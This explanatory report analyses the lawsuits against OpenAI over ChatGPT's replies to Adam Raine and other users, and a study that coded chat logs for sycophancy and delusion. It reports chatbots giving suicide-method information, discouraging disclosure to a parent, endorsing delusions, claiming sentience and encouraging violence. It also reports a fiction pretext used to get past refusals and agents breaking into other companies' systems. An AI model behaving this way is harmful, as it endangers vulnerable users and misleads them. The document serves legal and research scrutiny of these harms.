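To argue that ChatGPT fell short of what consumers expect, the lawyers cite replies in which it became Raine's confidant and then gave him information about suicide methods. To argue that its design was too risky, they need to show that a safer one was feasible. They point out that ChatGPT refused when Raine asked for a picture of a famous person, and that it refuses to reproduce copyrighted books. They describe this as stopping the conversation, but the refusal they quote ends by inviting him to ask for something else. It proves that OpenAI could make ChatGPT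 decline a request, which would have mattered a good deal when Raine asked about methods, but not that OpenAI had a working way to end conversations.

To prove failure to warn, the family must show that the danger was known, or knowable from the science of the time, and that ordinary users were unlikely to recognize it. Their lawyers use the flags as evidence of knowledge. The flags could show what OpenAI might have learned while Raine was using ChatGPT, but not what it knew in May 2024, when it released GPT-4o, the model he used. To show that the danger was hidden, the lawyers can quote his message that only ChatGPT knew of his attempts. The family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. The complaint says his parents would have prevented or monitored his use, but the chats can't establish that, so the parents will need to testify to it.

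To prove negligence, the family must show that OpenAI owed Raine a duty of care and failed to do what a reasonable company would have done. Their lawyers say such a company would have had consistent rules, thorough testing, hard stops for conversations about suicide, age checks and parental controls. They cite the chat record, in which Raine disclosed one attempt after another and ChatGPT went on to answer practical questions. Their evidence that OpenAI hurried GPT-4o through its tests comes from press reports and former employees. To win punitive damages, the family must also show that the company consciously disregarded the safety of users like Raine.

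California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The family must identify such a practice and a loss of money, and they cite the monthly subscription that Raine had paid for since at least January 2025. Their lawyers argue that ChatGPT's encouraging replies broke the state's law against deliberately aiding, advising or encouraging a suicide, and that its empathetic, open-ended questions amounted to therapy without the license the state requires of psychologists. The word "deliberately" is an obstacle because a transcript shows what the program wrote, and the lawyers will also need evidence of what people at OpenAI intended.

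This claim involves little money, but it is the basis for the court orders the family wants. The orders would require OpenAI to verify users' ages, get parents' consent for minors, end conversations automatically when suicide methods come up, tell parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts, and submit to quarterly audits.

**Wrongful death and survival.** A wrongful death claim compensates the parents for their own loss. They must prove that OpenAI's wrongful act or neglect caused the death, so this claim depends on the evidence for their other claims. In the survival action, they bring the claims Raine could have brought had he lived, including one for his suffering before death. The messages he wrote between his suicide attempts are direct evidence of that suffering, whatever a jury decides about its cause.

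### The alleged changes to the suicide rules

Ostrovsky (2025) reported in Time that the family's amended complaint of October 2025 added an allegation that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards on self-harm conversations in the months before the death. The lawyers say OpenAI made the changes on May 8, 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, and on February 12, 2025, to keep users engaged. *News Alert* describes the new theory as a move from "reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". OpenAI declined to discuss the specifics and said that it continually refines its systems, according to eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen’s Death*.

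Unlike most of the case, this part rests on public documents. The earliest, a set of guidelines from July 2022 reproduced in the amended complaint, lists kinds of "inappropriate content" that the chatbot should refuse with a reply such as "I can't answer that". One is self-harm, defined as content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" it. The lawyers read this as a ban on any discussion of suicide, but the wording is narrower. It clearly covers a request for instructions or for a story glorifying suicide, but a boy who writes that he feels suicidal isn't obviously asking for such content. The guideline also doesn't require the chatbot to end the conversation.

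In May 2024 OpenAI replaced the guidelines with the Model Spec, its published description of how it wants its models to behave. It said the chatbot "should not change or quit the conversation" when the subject is mental health. The lawyers quote this accurately and reasonably argue that it is in tension with the ban on encouraging self-harm. But *News Alert* calls staying engaged the "primary directive" and the ban a secondary one, while OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024) ranks the ban higher. The sentence that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm" is among the rules, which developers and users cannot override, and an example below it shows the chatbot refusing to answer a question about methods. The instruction not to quit is among the defaults, which they can override, and the next sentence refers the reader back to the ban.

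The examples also suggest why OpenAI wanted the chatbot to stay in the conversation. In one, the unacceptable answer to a suicidal user is for the chatbot to say that it doesn't feel comfortable and would rather talk about something else.

The lawyers are right that the list of "disallowed content" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) does not name self-harm. In May 2024 the self-harm ban was under the heading on hazardous information, which later became part of that list. In the February 2025 revision, OpenAI moved the ban to a section called "Take extra care in risky situations". The ban kept its wording, its refusal example and the highest level of authority, although *News Alert* says that the company downgraded it to an instruction to take care. The amended complaint concedes that the words were still there. OpenAI also broadened the passage on hazardous information. Apart from self-harm,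 the 2024 text had covered only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, while the new one barred detailed steps for any activity that could harm people.

The instruction the family objects to did get stronger, from "should not" quit the conversation to "should never". The lawyers say the revised guidance on mental health had three steps: acknowledge the emotion, provide reassurance, and continue the engagement. They say ChatGPT's reply to Adam Raine about owing his parents survival follows this pattern. But the steps are the lawyers' own summary, which omits the instructions in the same passage to avoid "unrealistic reassurances" and "normalizing harmful behavior".

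The family has a stronger argument about intent. The February text told the chatbot to assume good intentions and never to ask users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse. OpenAI wrote the second instruction for requests about illegal activity, but a model trained on it might well apply it to an ambiguous question about self-harm. The original complaint blamed both instructions on the rush to release GPT-4o in May 2024. The May text told the chatbot to ask clarifying questions when a request was markedly unclear.

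It is also hard to date a change in ChatGPT from a change in the Model Spec. The lawyers write that OpenAI "reprogrammed" ChatGPT, as if the Model Spec were code, but *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes it as guidelines for the researchers and trainers who shape a model through human feedback. The May 2024 version states that OpenAI had not yet used it in its current form, although parts came from guidance already in use. OpenAI released GPT-4o five days later, so the published document is very unlikely to have changed how the model behaved at launch. OpenAI's August 2025 post also dates the training toward empathetic replies to early 2023, more than a year before the supposed switch from refusal. The family can ask in discovery for the dated internal instructions to trainers, which would settle when the training changed.

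Raine's own record can't be used to compare ChatGPT before and after the May change, because he didn't begin using it regularly until September 2024. The lawyers stress that his use rose steeply after February 2025, but they date the "escape hatch" reply to the previous December and the first discussions of methods to January.

The comparison weakens the claim that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to behave as it did with Raine, but it may help the family elsewhere in the case. ChatGPT broke both the 2024 and 2025 versions of OpenAI's published rules when it discouraged Raine from confiding in his mother and answered questions about his preparations. OpenAI would therefore have trouble arguing that the product worked as intended.

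On the day the suit was filed, OpenAI admitted that its safeguards can weaken in long conversations. In the amended complaint, the lawyers cite this admission as proof that the company knew of a defect, but they also call it a distraction from the rule changes, because ChatGPT sometimes gave Raine no warning even in a first exchange.

The plaintiffs want the old refusal rule back, but the expert advice they cite differs from that rule. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it is not human and urging the user to contact someone they trust or, in the United States, to call or text 988. This is closer to the sample reply in the Model Spec, which gives the same number, than to "I can't answer that". The clinicians' message adds a plain statement that the chatbot can't provide the support the person needs.

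### OpenAI's answer and the family's replies

OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025. It denied causing the death and said that, to the extent any cause could be identified, it was Raine's misuse of ChatGPT. The company submitted the chat transcripts to the court under seal and said that the complaint's excerpts needed more context. Sealing them protects the family's privacy but prevents outsiders from checking either side's selection. The family's replies to OpenAI's defenses come partly from the complaints, which anticipated several of them, and partly from public statements by their lawyer, Jay Edelson.

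OpenAI's most quoted point is that ChatGPT directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times. The family does not deny the referrals, but their lawyers call them perfunctory and say that ChatGPT then gave him what he had asked for, so the hotline numbers created a false impression of safety. The count of referrals has the same weakness as the family's count of mentions. A hundred good replies do not make up for the one on March 27, and it is unclear from the total whether "talk to someone you trust" counts as a referral. The useful evidence would be what ChatGPT wrote in the turns after each referral.

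The company also said that Raine's suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT. The complaint itself quotes him telling the chatbot that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. This is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' portrait of an optimistic teenager whose decline began with the chats. They reply that vulnerable users were foreseeable and that ChatGPT made his condition worse. In law, an existing illness doesn't excuse someone who aggravates it, but the illness does make it harder to show that he would have lived without ChatGPT, and the transcript alone can't settle that.

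OpenAI says Raine had other sources of information about suicide. His family answers that he died by the method ChatGPT had described, hours after it responded to a photograph of his preparations. ChatGPT's factual answers matter less if he could have found the same facts elsewhere. But his access to other sources has little bearing on the replies that discouraged him from letting his mother know, since no reference page would have given him those.

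OpenAI also argued that Adam Raine got around the safeguards by pretending his questions were for fiction. In one exchange in the complaint, ChatGPT resisted until he said he was building a character, and then it answered. But his family's lawyers also quote an earlier reply in which ChatGPT offered to help if he was asking "from a writing or world-building angle", and they argue that it taught him the pretext. The order of the two messages supports them for this exchange, though he may have used the pretext before. OpenAI's argument is weakest for the final night, when he described his purpose plainly and ChatGPT replied that he didn't have to sugarcoat it.

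Finally, OpenAI said that Raine had broken its terms of use, which require anyone under 18 to have a parent's permission and forbid using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protections. Edelson replied that the company was blaming a boy for using ChatGPT as it was designed to be used. The complaint alleges that OpenAI did not verify ages, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that Raine was 16.

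A breach of the terms may matter under the contract, but misuse is a poor defense to a product claim if the manufacturer could foresee it. The family can cite OpenAI's own rules as evidence that it could. Both versions of the Model Spec include an example in which a user writes to the chatbot that they have let everyone down and might kill themselves.

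## The later lawsuits and what the courts have decided

On November 6, 2025, ten weeks after the Raines sued, lawyers filed seven more suits against OpenAI in California. Many other private plaintiffs and nine states have since sued. The main rulings so far are about whether and where cases can go ahead. None decides whether a chatbot caused a death or a delusion.

### The seven suits of November 2025

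Relatives of people who died by suicide brought four of the suits, and users who survived brought the other three. The Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project represent the plaintiffs in all seven. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative. OpenAI called the cases "incredibly heartbreaking" and said it was reviewing the filings.

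Eight days later the lawyers asked for one judge to handle these cases and Raine together. The law blog The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* published their motion with the warning that it is "a partisan presentation". It is still the handiest summary of the seven suits:

| User | Age | County | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zane Shamblin | 23 | Los Angeles | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death |
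| Joseph Ceccanti | 48 | Los Angeles | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death |
| Amaurie Lacey | 17 | San Francisco | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death |
| Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 | San Francisco | Delusions, suicidal thoughts, death |
| Hannah Madden | 32 | Los Angeles | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Jacob Irwin | 30 | San Francisco | Delusions, suicidal thoughts |
| Allan Brooks | 48 | Los Angeles | Delusions |

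The motion gives two ages for Enneking and lists a wrongful death claim for Madden and Irwin, who are alive. It also says that every user, including Adam Raine, suffered from "AI-related delusional disorder". That isn't a recognized diagnosis, and the Raines' complaint is about suicidal thoughts. The shared label makes the cases look more alike, which helps lawyers who want to join them, but it means the motion can't be used to count how many of these users had delusions.

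The four families in the November suits also rely on criminal law. Under a rule called negligence per se, a court can presume that a defendant who broke a safety law was careless. All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging a suicide, so they face the same difficulty as the Raines in proving intent. Shamblin's parents also cite the law against manslaughter.

Shamblin's parents have alleged more than they had to. According to the law firm McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they claim that ChatGPT caused their son's mental illness as well as his suicide, and that it did so after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If his account holds enough conversations from before the upgrade, an expert can compare replies from before and after it, which wasn't possible with Raine's record.

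### What the survivors have to prove

The families of Lacey and Enneking must prove what caused the two deaths, though nobody will dispute that the deaths occurred. Brooks, Irwin and Madden must first prove that they were injured, then what the injury was, when it started and what losses it caused.

Someone who spends three weeks convinced of a bad mathematical theory has been misled, but may have nothing to claim for unless the belief led to something like illness, treatment or lost work. In California negligence cases, courts also generally require emotional distress to be serious if the plaintiff has no physical injury. So these plaintiffs will need medical records and expert witnesses, and the experts may disagree, as a psychiatrist and a therapist already have about Brooks.

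When a plaintiff's illness began matters as much as the diagnosis. If a plaintiff was already ill, working out how much harm ChatGPT added requires evidence from outside the chat log. The three survivors also can't use the law against encouraging suicide the way the bereaved families do.

Survivors can testify about what they believed and what they would have done if ChatGPT had disagreed, whereas Raine's parents can only infer this about their son. Survivors also don't have to show that someone would otherwise be alive. But OpenAI's lawyers can question them under oath and ask for their medical histories and an examination by a doctor of the company's choosing.

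### Twelve cases before one judge

Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court heard the motion on January 30, 2026, and granted it four days later. His *Order Re* (2026) joined twelve cases as Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) 5431. The twelve were the seven November suits, Raine, and four later suits, including First County Bank's suit over the death of Suzanne Adams. Murphy left out a thirteenth case because he had seen no evidence that its lawyers had given proper notice.

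Unlike a class action, coordination leaves each plaintiff with a separate case to prove, and the judge can hold separate trials. The benefit is in preparing the cases together. The plaintiffs' lawyers argued that the cases involved the same company and the same version of its product. Without coordination, they said, OpenAI's employees would have to give the same testimony several times, and judges in different counties might contradict one another.

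OpenAI supported the motion. Matthew Raine and First County Bank opposed it, but the order doesn't record their reasons. The most likely reason is delay, since the Raines had sued first and Murphy's order stopped all twelve cases until a permanent judge took over. In the meantime, the parties had to keep discussing any discovery already under way, but no one could ask a judge to enforce it, and OpenAI could not press any challenge to the complaints. Murphy also canceled the hearing on OpenAI's own earlier request for a stay, because his order had made that request pointless.

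The opponents also stood to lose some control, because the court in a coordinated proceeding can choose lawyers to lead for all the plaintiffs. It later picked Rachel Lanier, whose firm represents Shamblin's parents, as one of them. The Lanier Law Firm's announcement, *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation*, put the number of coordinated suits at 19 by August 2026. *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), published on December 1 by the local news site The San Francisco Focal, put it at 33 and named the judge as Ethan Schulman.

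The rise from 12 to 33 is weak evidence of whether the harm is becoming more common, because the lawyers were already investigating dozens of other potential claimants in November 2025 and a case can take months to prepare. But the growth weakens their argument that the cases are nearly identical.

Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. That October, Tech Justice Law (2026), formerly the Tech Justice Law Project, and other lawyers filed four suits in San Francisco, including one for his father. They allege that Habib had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that persuaded him that life was suffering. They also allege that when he expressed suicidal thoughts in March, ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted anyone. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, so his last conversations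 were almost certainly with a newer model. The lawyers nevertheless expect his case to join a proceeding that they describe as being about GPT-4o.

His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that the words "eudaimonia", a Greek term for living well, and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions. As with the counts in Raine, the number doesn't show who raised the subject. The lawyers say ChatGPT did, and the opening turns of those sessions would show whether they are right.

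Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued on the same day, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis and that they are now recovering. They will have to prove the same things as Brooks. James Gates brought the fourth suit.

### What judges have decided

The first important ruling came in a case against another company. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after long use of Character.AI, an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. At that stage a judge assumes the complaint is true and decides only whether the law would then offer a remedy, so Conway made no finding about what the chatbot had done to Setzer.

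Character Technologies had argued that the First Amendment barred the suit because users have a right to receive what the chatbot writes. If a court accepted that argument in full, it could end most cases of this kind before plaintiffs saw any company documents. Conway was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech at that stage. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) cites her ruling as relevant to the OpenAI cases. The ruling is narrower than people often suggest, because she did not hold that a chatbot's output can never be speech, and the company was free to raise the argument again with more evidence.

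Conway also let the product liability claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That line is hard to draw in a case about a chatbot's words. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, the judge accepted that Garcia had alleged enough about Google's help and knowledge to keep Google in the case, and that the court had jurisdiction over the founders.

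Conway's ruling doesn't bind a court in California, and no higher court will review it. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, and did not disclose the terms.

In San Francisco the main dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls it a service in its filings. Strict liability applies to products, so if Schulman agrees with OpenAI, the plaintiffs would lose the claims that are easiest to prove, though they could still pursue negligence claims. The families reply that they are suing over design choices, such as how intimate ChatGPT's replies are, and that a design can be defective whether ChatGPT is called a product or a service. The San Francisco Focal still described the product-or-service dispute as a central question on December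 1, 2026. The plaintiffs' lawyers also expect OpenAI to argue that the First Amendment protects it.

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and two suits with the same kinds of claims followed. First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco in December 2025, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's delusions and helped direct them at his mother (Fortune, 2025). Emily Lyons, who administers Soelberg's estate, sued OpenAI in federal court the same month. A California coordination proceeding can't include a federal case, so the two suits have gone ahead separately.

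OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because it was so similar to the bank's. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on April 13, 2026. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he explained that whether ChatGPT caused Soelberg to harm himself is a different question from whether it caused him to harm his mother. OpenAI might have known about one danger and not the other, which matters for a claim that it failed to warn. The Daily Journal reported that he criticized OpenAI for suggesting that federal courts have to give way to similar state cases.

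The headline that OpenAI "can't duck" federal claims is accurate but could mislead readers. Seeborg decided that two courts could proceed at the same time, and he did not weigh any of the messages.

His distinction will still matter later, because a jury could read the same chats and hold OpenAI responsible for Soelberg's death but not his mother's, or the reverse. The bank has to overcome the fact that Soelberg committed the killing. Lyons's difficulty is that her own complaint describes a delusional world that Soelberg was "more than ready to believe". Her lawyers presumably mean that OpenAI should have expected users like him, but OpenAI can quote the phrase as an admission that he was already ill.

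### The states' suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Florida had sued in June over similar concerns. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies long identical passages in the eight October complaints, which share outside lawyers. The complaints therefore should not be treated as eight separate investigations that reached the same result.

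The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that ChatGPT was safe when it was not. They need different evidence from the Raines, who must connect ChatGPT's replies to their son's death. A state must mainly show what OpenAI said, who was meant to hear it, and that it was false or misleading. Under many consumer protection laws, an attorney general can win without proving that any particular person was harmed. In such a case, a chat in which ChatGPT encouraged a delusion is an example of the product falling short of OpenAI's claims, and the user's medical history hardly matters.

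The states object to the claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable", which OpenAI can defend as general praise that no one takes as a guarantee. More specific statements will be easier to attack, such as the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+ and OpenAI's pledge to devote more of its computing power to safety research, which the states say it didn't keep.

The timing of OpenAI's statements will matter too. In August 2025, the company admitted a problem with its safeguards in long conversations. That admission helps the states challenge earlier reassurances if they can show that OpenAI already knew about the problem. OpenAI can defend later statements by saying it had disclosed the problem, and the states would then have to argue that few parents read a company's blog.

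Besides delusions and suicide, the complaints cover violence, dangerous medical advice, poor tax advice, the collection of children's data, and AI agents that broke into other companies' computers. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of such agents. A state could win or settle on children's data without establishing anything about delusions. So could the plaintiffs in a proposed class action about children's data, which a mother and her two children filed in federal court on October 13.

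OpenAI told the states that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with states on industry-wide policies. It now faces similar claims in nine state courts, and no procedure like California's can bring those cases before one judge, so the rulings may conflict.

### What discovery can bring out

Plaintiffs can demand evidence in discovery, and a judge can enforce those demands, while reporters depend on what users, relatives and former employees are willing to give them. Lawyers for the November plaintiffs estimated that preparing the first eight cases would require questioning at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and collecting terabytes of files.

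Unpublished test results are probably the most valuable of these files. Internal records could show whether anyone tested GPT-4o in long conversations before its release, what happened, and who read the results. If staff ran such tests and saw the problem, the plaintiffs could show that the company knew about it. If nobody ran them, the plaintiffs would have a weaker argument that the company ignored a warning but a stronger one that it was careless.

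OpenAI's classifier logs should show whether the system flagged Raine's messages while he was alive, what threshold applied, and whether a flag triggered any action.

Emails and minutes from before the launch of GPT-4o would test the claim that OpenAI overrode internal warnings. Much of the public evidence for that claim comes from the recollections of former employees. The documents may confirm those recollections, or they may show that the warnings were vaguer or about something else.

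Discovery can also fill gaps in the record of conversations. The reporters who covered Soelberg had only the chats he filmed, and OpenAI may hold the rest. An unrelated case suggests that a court can order disclosure quickly. A woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days, in April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered the company to give her lawyers copies of the man's chat logs, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

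Courts can order much larger disclosures. In November 2025 a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to give news publishers suing it over copyright 20 million ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed. The publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles. The law firm Anderson Kill's *AI Weekly Update for the Week of November 2, 2025* (2025) called the dispute possibly the first significant test of whether litigants can obtain an AI system's logs. Plaintiffs in the delusion cases could ask for a similar sample, though OpenAI would object that strangers' conversations about their mental health are far more sensitive.

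Most of this material may never reach the public. A protective order lets a company mark documents as confidential, and the other side may then use them only in the lawsuit. The lawyers in JCCP 5431 said from the start that they expected complex orders of this kind. There are good reasons for these orders, since the files will include medical records, other users' chats and details that could help people get around the safeguards. But the same order can also keep an embarrassing company email about a launch date confidential.

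California courts presume that records filed with them are public, and a judge must find a strong enough reason to seal one. The presumption doesn't cover documents that lawyers exchange but never file, or those filed with discovery motions. A document is most likely to become public when a party relies on it to argue that the case should or shouldn't go to trial, or shows it to a jury.

A settlement can prevent both. After settling, plaintiffs usually have to return or destroy the confidential files, and the terms are often secret, as they were in Garcia. The lawyers who asked for coordination listed settlement among its benefits, because defendants in mass litigation rarely settle until the cases are in one place. The coordinated proceeding gives the families their best chance of obtaining OpenAI's records, but it also makes the cases more likely to settle before anyone else can read them.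 States usually publish their settlement terms, but those may include only a payment and a list of promises, without the evidence.

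## Measuring what a chatbot does across thousands of messages

The Raines' lawyers counted mentions of suicide, but a word count doesn't show whether a message warned against suicide or encouraged it. That requires classifying each message by its meaning, which few people could do by hand for a log of 20,000 messages. Social scientists have long classified passages in interviews and newspaper archives this way, a method called coding. Researchers have adapted it to chat logs by having a language model do most of the labeling.

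### From transcript to data

A code is a label with a written definition, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient". For their March 2026 study, Moore and colleagues drew up 53 codes based on their reading of the logs and on psychiatric rating scales, then cut them to 28. Eighteen apply to the chatbot's messages and ten to the user's. DelusionEval, a later test of long conversations, reuses these codes.

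Much of each definition lists what doesn't count. The code for delusional thinking covers beliefs that are impossible or extremely implausible, but leaves out fiction, jokes and common beliefs such as astrology. A love poem the chatbot drafts for the user to send to someone else doesn't count as romantic interest from the chatbot. The team tested the codes on samples, looked at where people and the model disagreed, and revised the definitions over three rounds.

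A ChatGPT export stores each conversation as a tree, with a new branch wherever the user edited a message or asked for another reply. Moore and colleagues kept one branch of each conversation, normally the one that was current at export. This makes the transcript readable but drops replies that the user saw and rejected. For example, the data would include only the flattering answer if someone had regenerated a skeptical one until a flattering one appeared.

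People then label a sample. For each code, the team took ten messages that the model had marked and ten at random, 560 in all. Three raters judged each message without seeing the model's label. The share of messages on which raters agree can be misleading, because two people who rarely apply a code will agree on most messages by luck. Researchers therefore use a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

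A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The human raters reached 0.613 among themselves. The model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, matched the human majority on 77.9% of the messages. Chance would have produced about 49%, given how often the model and the humans applied the codes, so the kappa between them is 0.57. That is respectable for such subjective labels, but the human raters all helped write the study, and outsiders working from the written definitions might agree less.

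Gemini scored every message in the logs from 0 to 10 on each code that applied to its sender. The team counted a score of 7 or more as a match for most codes, but required 9 for the codes about harm and a few others to reduce false alarms.

### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

In a hypothetical example, a log has 1,000 chatbot replies, of which 200 (20%) are validating by the written definition. A classifier detects 80% of the validating replies and wrongly marks 10% of the others as validating. It marks 160 replies correctly and 80 wrongly, for a total of 240 (24%). If it wrongly marked 20% of the others instead, the total would be 320 (32%).

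Errors can also lower a count. If 600 of the replies were validating, the first classifier would correctly mark 480 of them and wrongly mark 40 others, giving 52% instead of 60%. Classifiers tend to undercount common behavior and overcount rare behavior, because when a behavior is rare there are many more other messages to mark by mistake.

If the error rates are known, the correction is simple:

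true share = (marked share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

For the first classifier and the original log, this gives (0.24 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.20, the right answer.

To find the classifier's error rates, people have to label a random sample of replies. A sample of 200 would contain about 160 replies that aren't validating, too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of 6% or 14%. The corrected share of validating replies would be 24% at the lower rate and 15% at the higher one. The sample should also cover both the early and late parts of the log, because a classifier that makes more false alarms on the stranger language of later messages could make validation seem to rise.

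In Moore and colleagues' random sample of 280 messages, human reviewers, by majority vote, found a match in 25 and Gemini found one in 49. They agreed on 19 of these. Gemini found almost twice as many matches as people did, and the study's published shares are not corrected for this. Halving every share would not correct them reliably, because error rates vary widely between codes, and ten random messages per code are too few to estimate each code's rate. Moore and colleagues recommend using the tool only for broad statistics or to select messages for people to check.

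### Nineteen people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues collected logs from September 2025 to January 2026 through a survey they advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth. The Human Line Project supplied other logs with the users' consent, and journalists referred some people whose stories they had investigated. The team left out logs that were in other languages, were hard to process, or showed no evidence of delusions.

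The remaining 19 people had 4,761 conversations. Half had 14 messages or fewer, and the longest had 5,067. One person supplied 31% of the messages. Of the messages with a known model, most came from conversations with GPT-4o and 11.8% from conversations with GPT-5.

Nine of the logs involved new pseudoscientific theories, and nine involved discussions of whether the AI was sentient. One user was writing a screenplay and developed romantic feelings for a character the chatbot played. Another came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future and decided to notify space agencies. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

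Delusions appear in every log partly because the team excluded logs without them. The study can describe what happens in a delusional spiral, but its percentages don't apply to ChatGPT users in general. A random sample of users would remove this limit, and developers are best placed to draw one because they hold the records. Moore and colleagues ask them to share anonymized data on harmful and borderline cases with independent researchers.

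### What the chatbots wrote

The table gives the results for the main codes. The last column shows how many of the messages that Gemini marked in the validation sample were also marked by most of the human raters.

| Code | Average share of messages | Marked messages that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot praises or encourages the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Chatbot uses metaphysical themes | 41.7% | 13 of 14 |
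| Chatbot ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot endorses a delusion | 29.4% | 9 of 12 |
| Chatbot claims or implies that it is sentient | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User treats the chatbot as a person | 18.7% | 10 of 13 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |

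The figure for sentience is among the most reliable, and such claims appeared in all but one of the logs. The figure for grand significance is much less reliable. The human raters also agreed poorly with one another on that code (kappa 0.17), so the problem may lie in the definition as much as in Gemini.

These shares are averages across participants, which keeps the heaviest users from dominating. Gemini marked 45,086 chatbot messages as romantic. That is roughly 23% of the chatbots' messages if they wrote about half of the total, but the average across participants is 9.1%.

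The share of messages that endorsed delusions was about twice as high for chatbots as for users. This doesn't show that the chatbots were leading users into delusion, because chatbots wrote longer messages, which had more chances to include a sentence that fit a coding category.

Moore and colleagues reported that more than 45% of all messages in the study showed signs of delusions, but that category is much broader than delusional belief. It includes metaphysical themes such as souls and astrology, as well as messages that treat the chatbot as a person. They put the overall share of chatbot messages that were sycophantic at more than 80% in one place and more than 70% in another. Their summary on a Stanford website uses the lower figure.

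The study also has no comparison group. A long conversation about a novel or a business plan, say 500 messages, may contain a lot of praise too, and without coding such conversations researchers can't tell which behaviors are more common in delusional spirals. They could match each log with ordinary conversations of similar length and subject, from the same model and month, and have raters code both without knowing which was which. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that their codes can't distinguish delusional conversations from others.

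### Replies to suicidal and violent messages

Two of the researchers read every user message that Gemini had marked as suicidal or violent. They confirmed 69 of 81 suicidal messages and 82 of 133 violent ones. Their review removed false alarms but couldn't recover messages Gemini had missed, such as those that used a euphemism for suicide.

The team then looked at the next three messages, which normally include two chatbot replies. After a suicidal message, the chatbot acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of cases and discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help in 56.4%. It encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9% of cases, or about seven of the 69. The categories overlap. Acknowledging feelings isn't a failure in itself, since talking about suicidal thoughts can help people.

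The replies to violent messages were worse. The chatbot discouraged violence in 16.7% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 33.3%. Moore and colleagues give 17% for encouragement in one passage, but they probably put the discouragement figure there by mistake, because the figure for encouragement is a third in both their introduction and their chart.

These rates are more informative than the counts in the Raine case because they connect what the user disclosed with what the chatbot wrote next. But they describe very few people, since only three participants sent five or more suicidal messages and only two sent five or more violent ones. The same reply can also count more than once when several such messages come close together.

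The researchers checked all the users' messages in this part of the study but not all the chatbot's replies. In the validation sample, people confirmed only three of the ten replies that Gemini had marked as facilitating self-harm, and three of ten for violence. Gemini may be more accurate when the user has just written something explicitly suicidal or violent. Reading those replies would take an afternoon, but until someone does, the figures of 9.9% and 33.3% are uncertain.

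### Which behaviors go with long conversations

Moore and colleagues used the same three-message window to study romance. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it too, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Part of the second result follows from the definitions, because a chatbot message saying "I love you" meets both. The usual rate comes from all participants, including those who never flirted with a chatbot, so both ratios partly reflect differences between people. Comparing each participant with their own usual rate would remove those differences.

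To study length, the team fitted a regression for each code:

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

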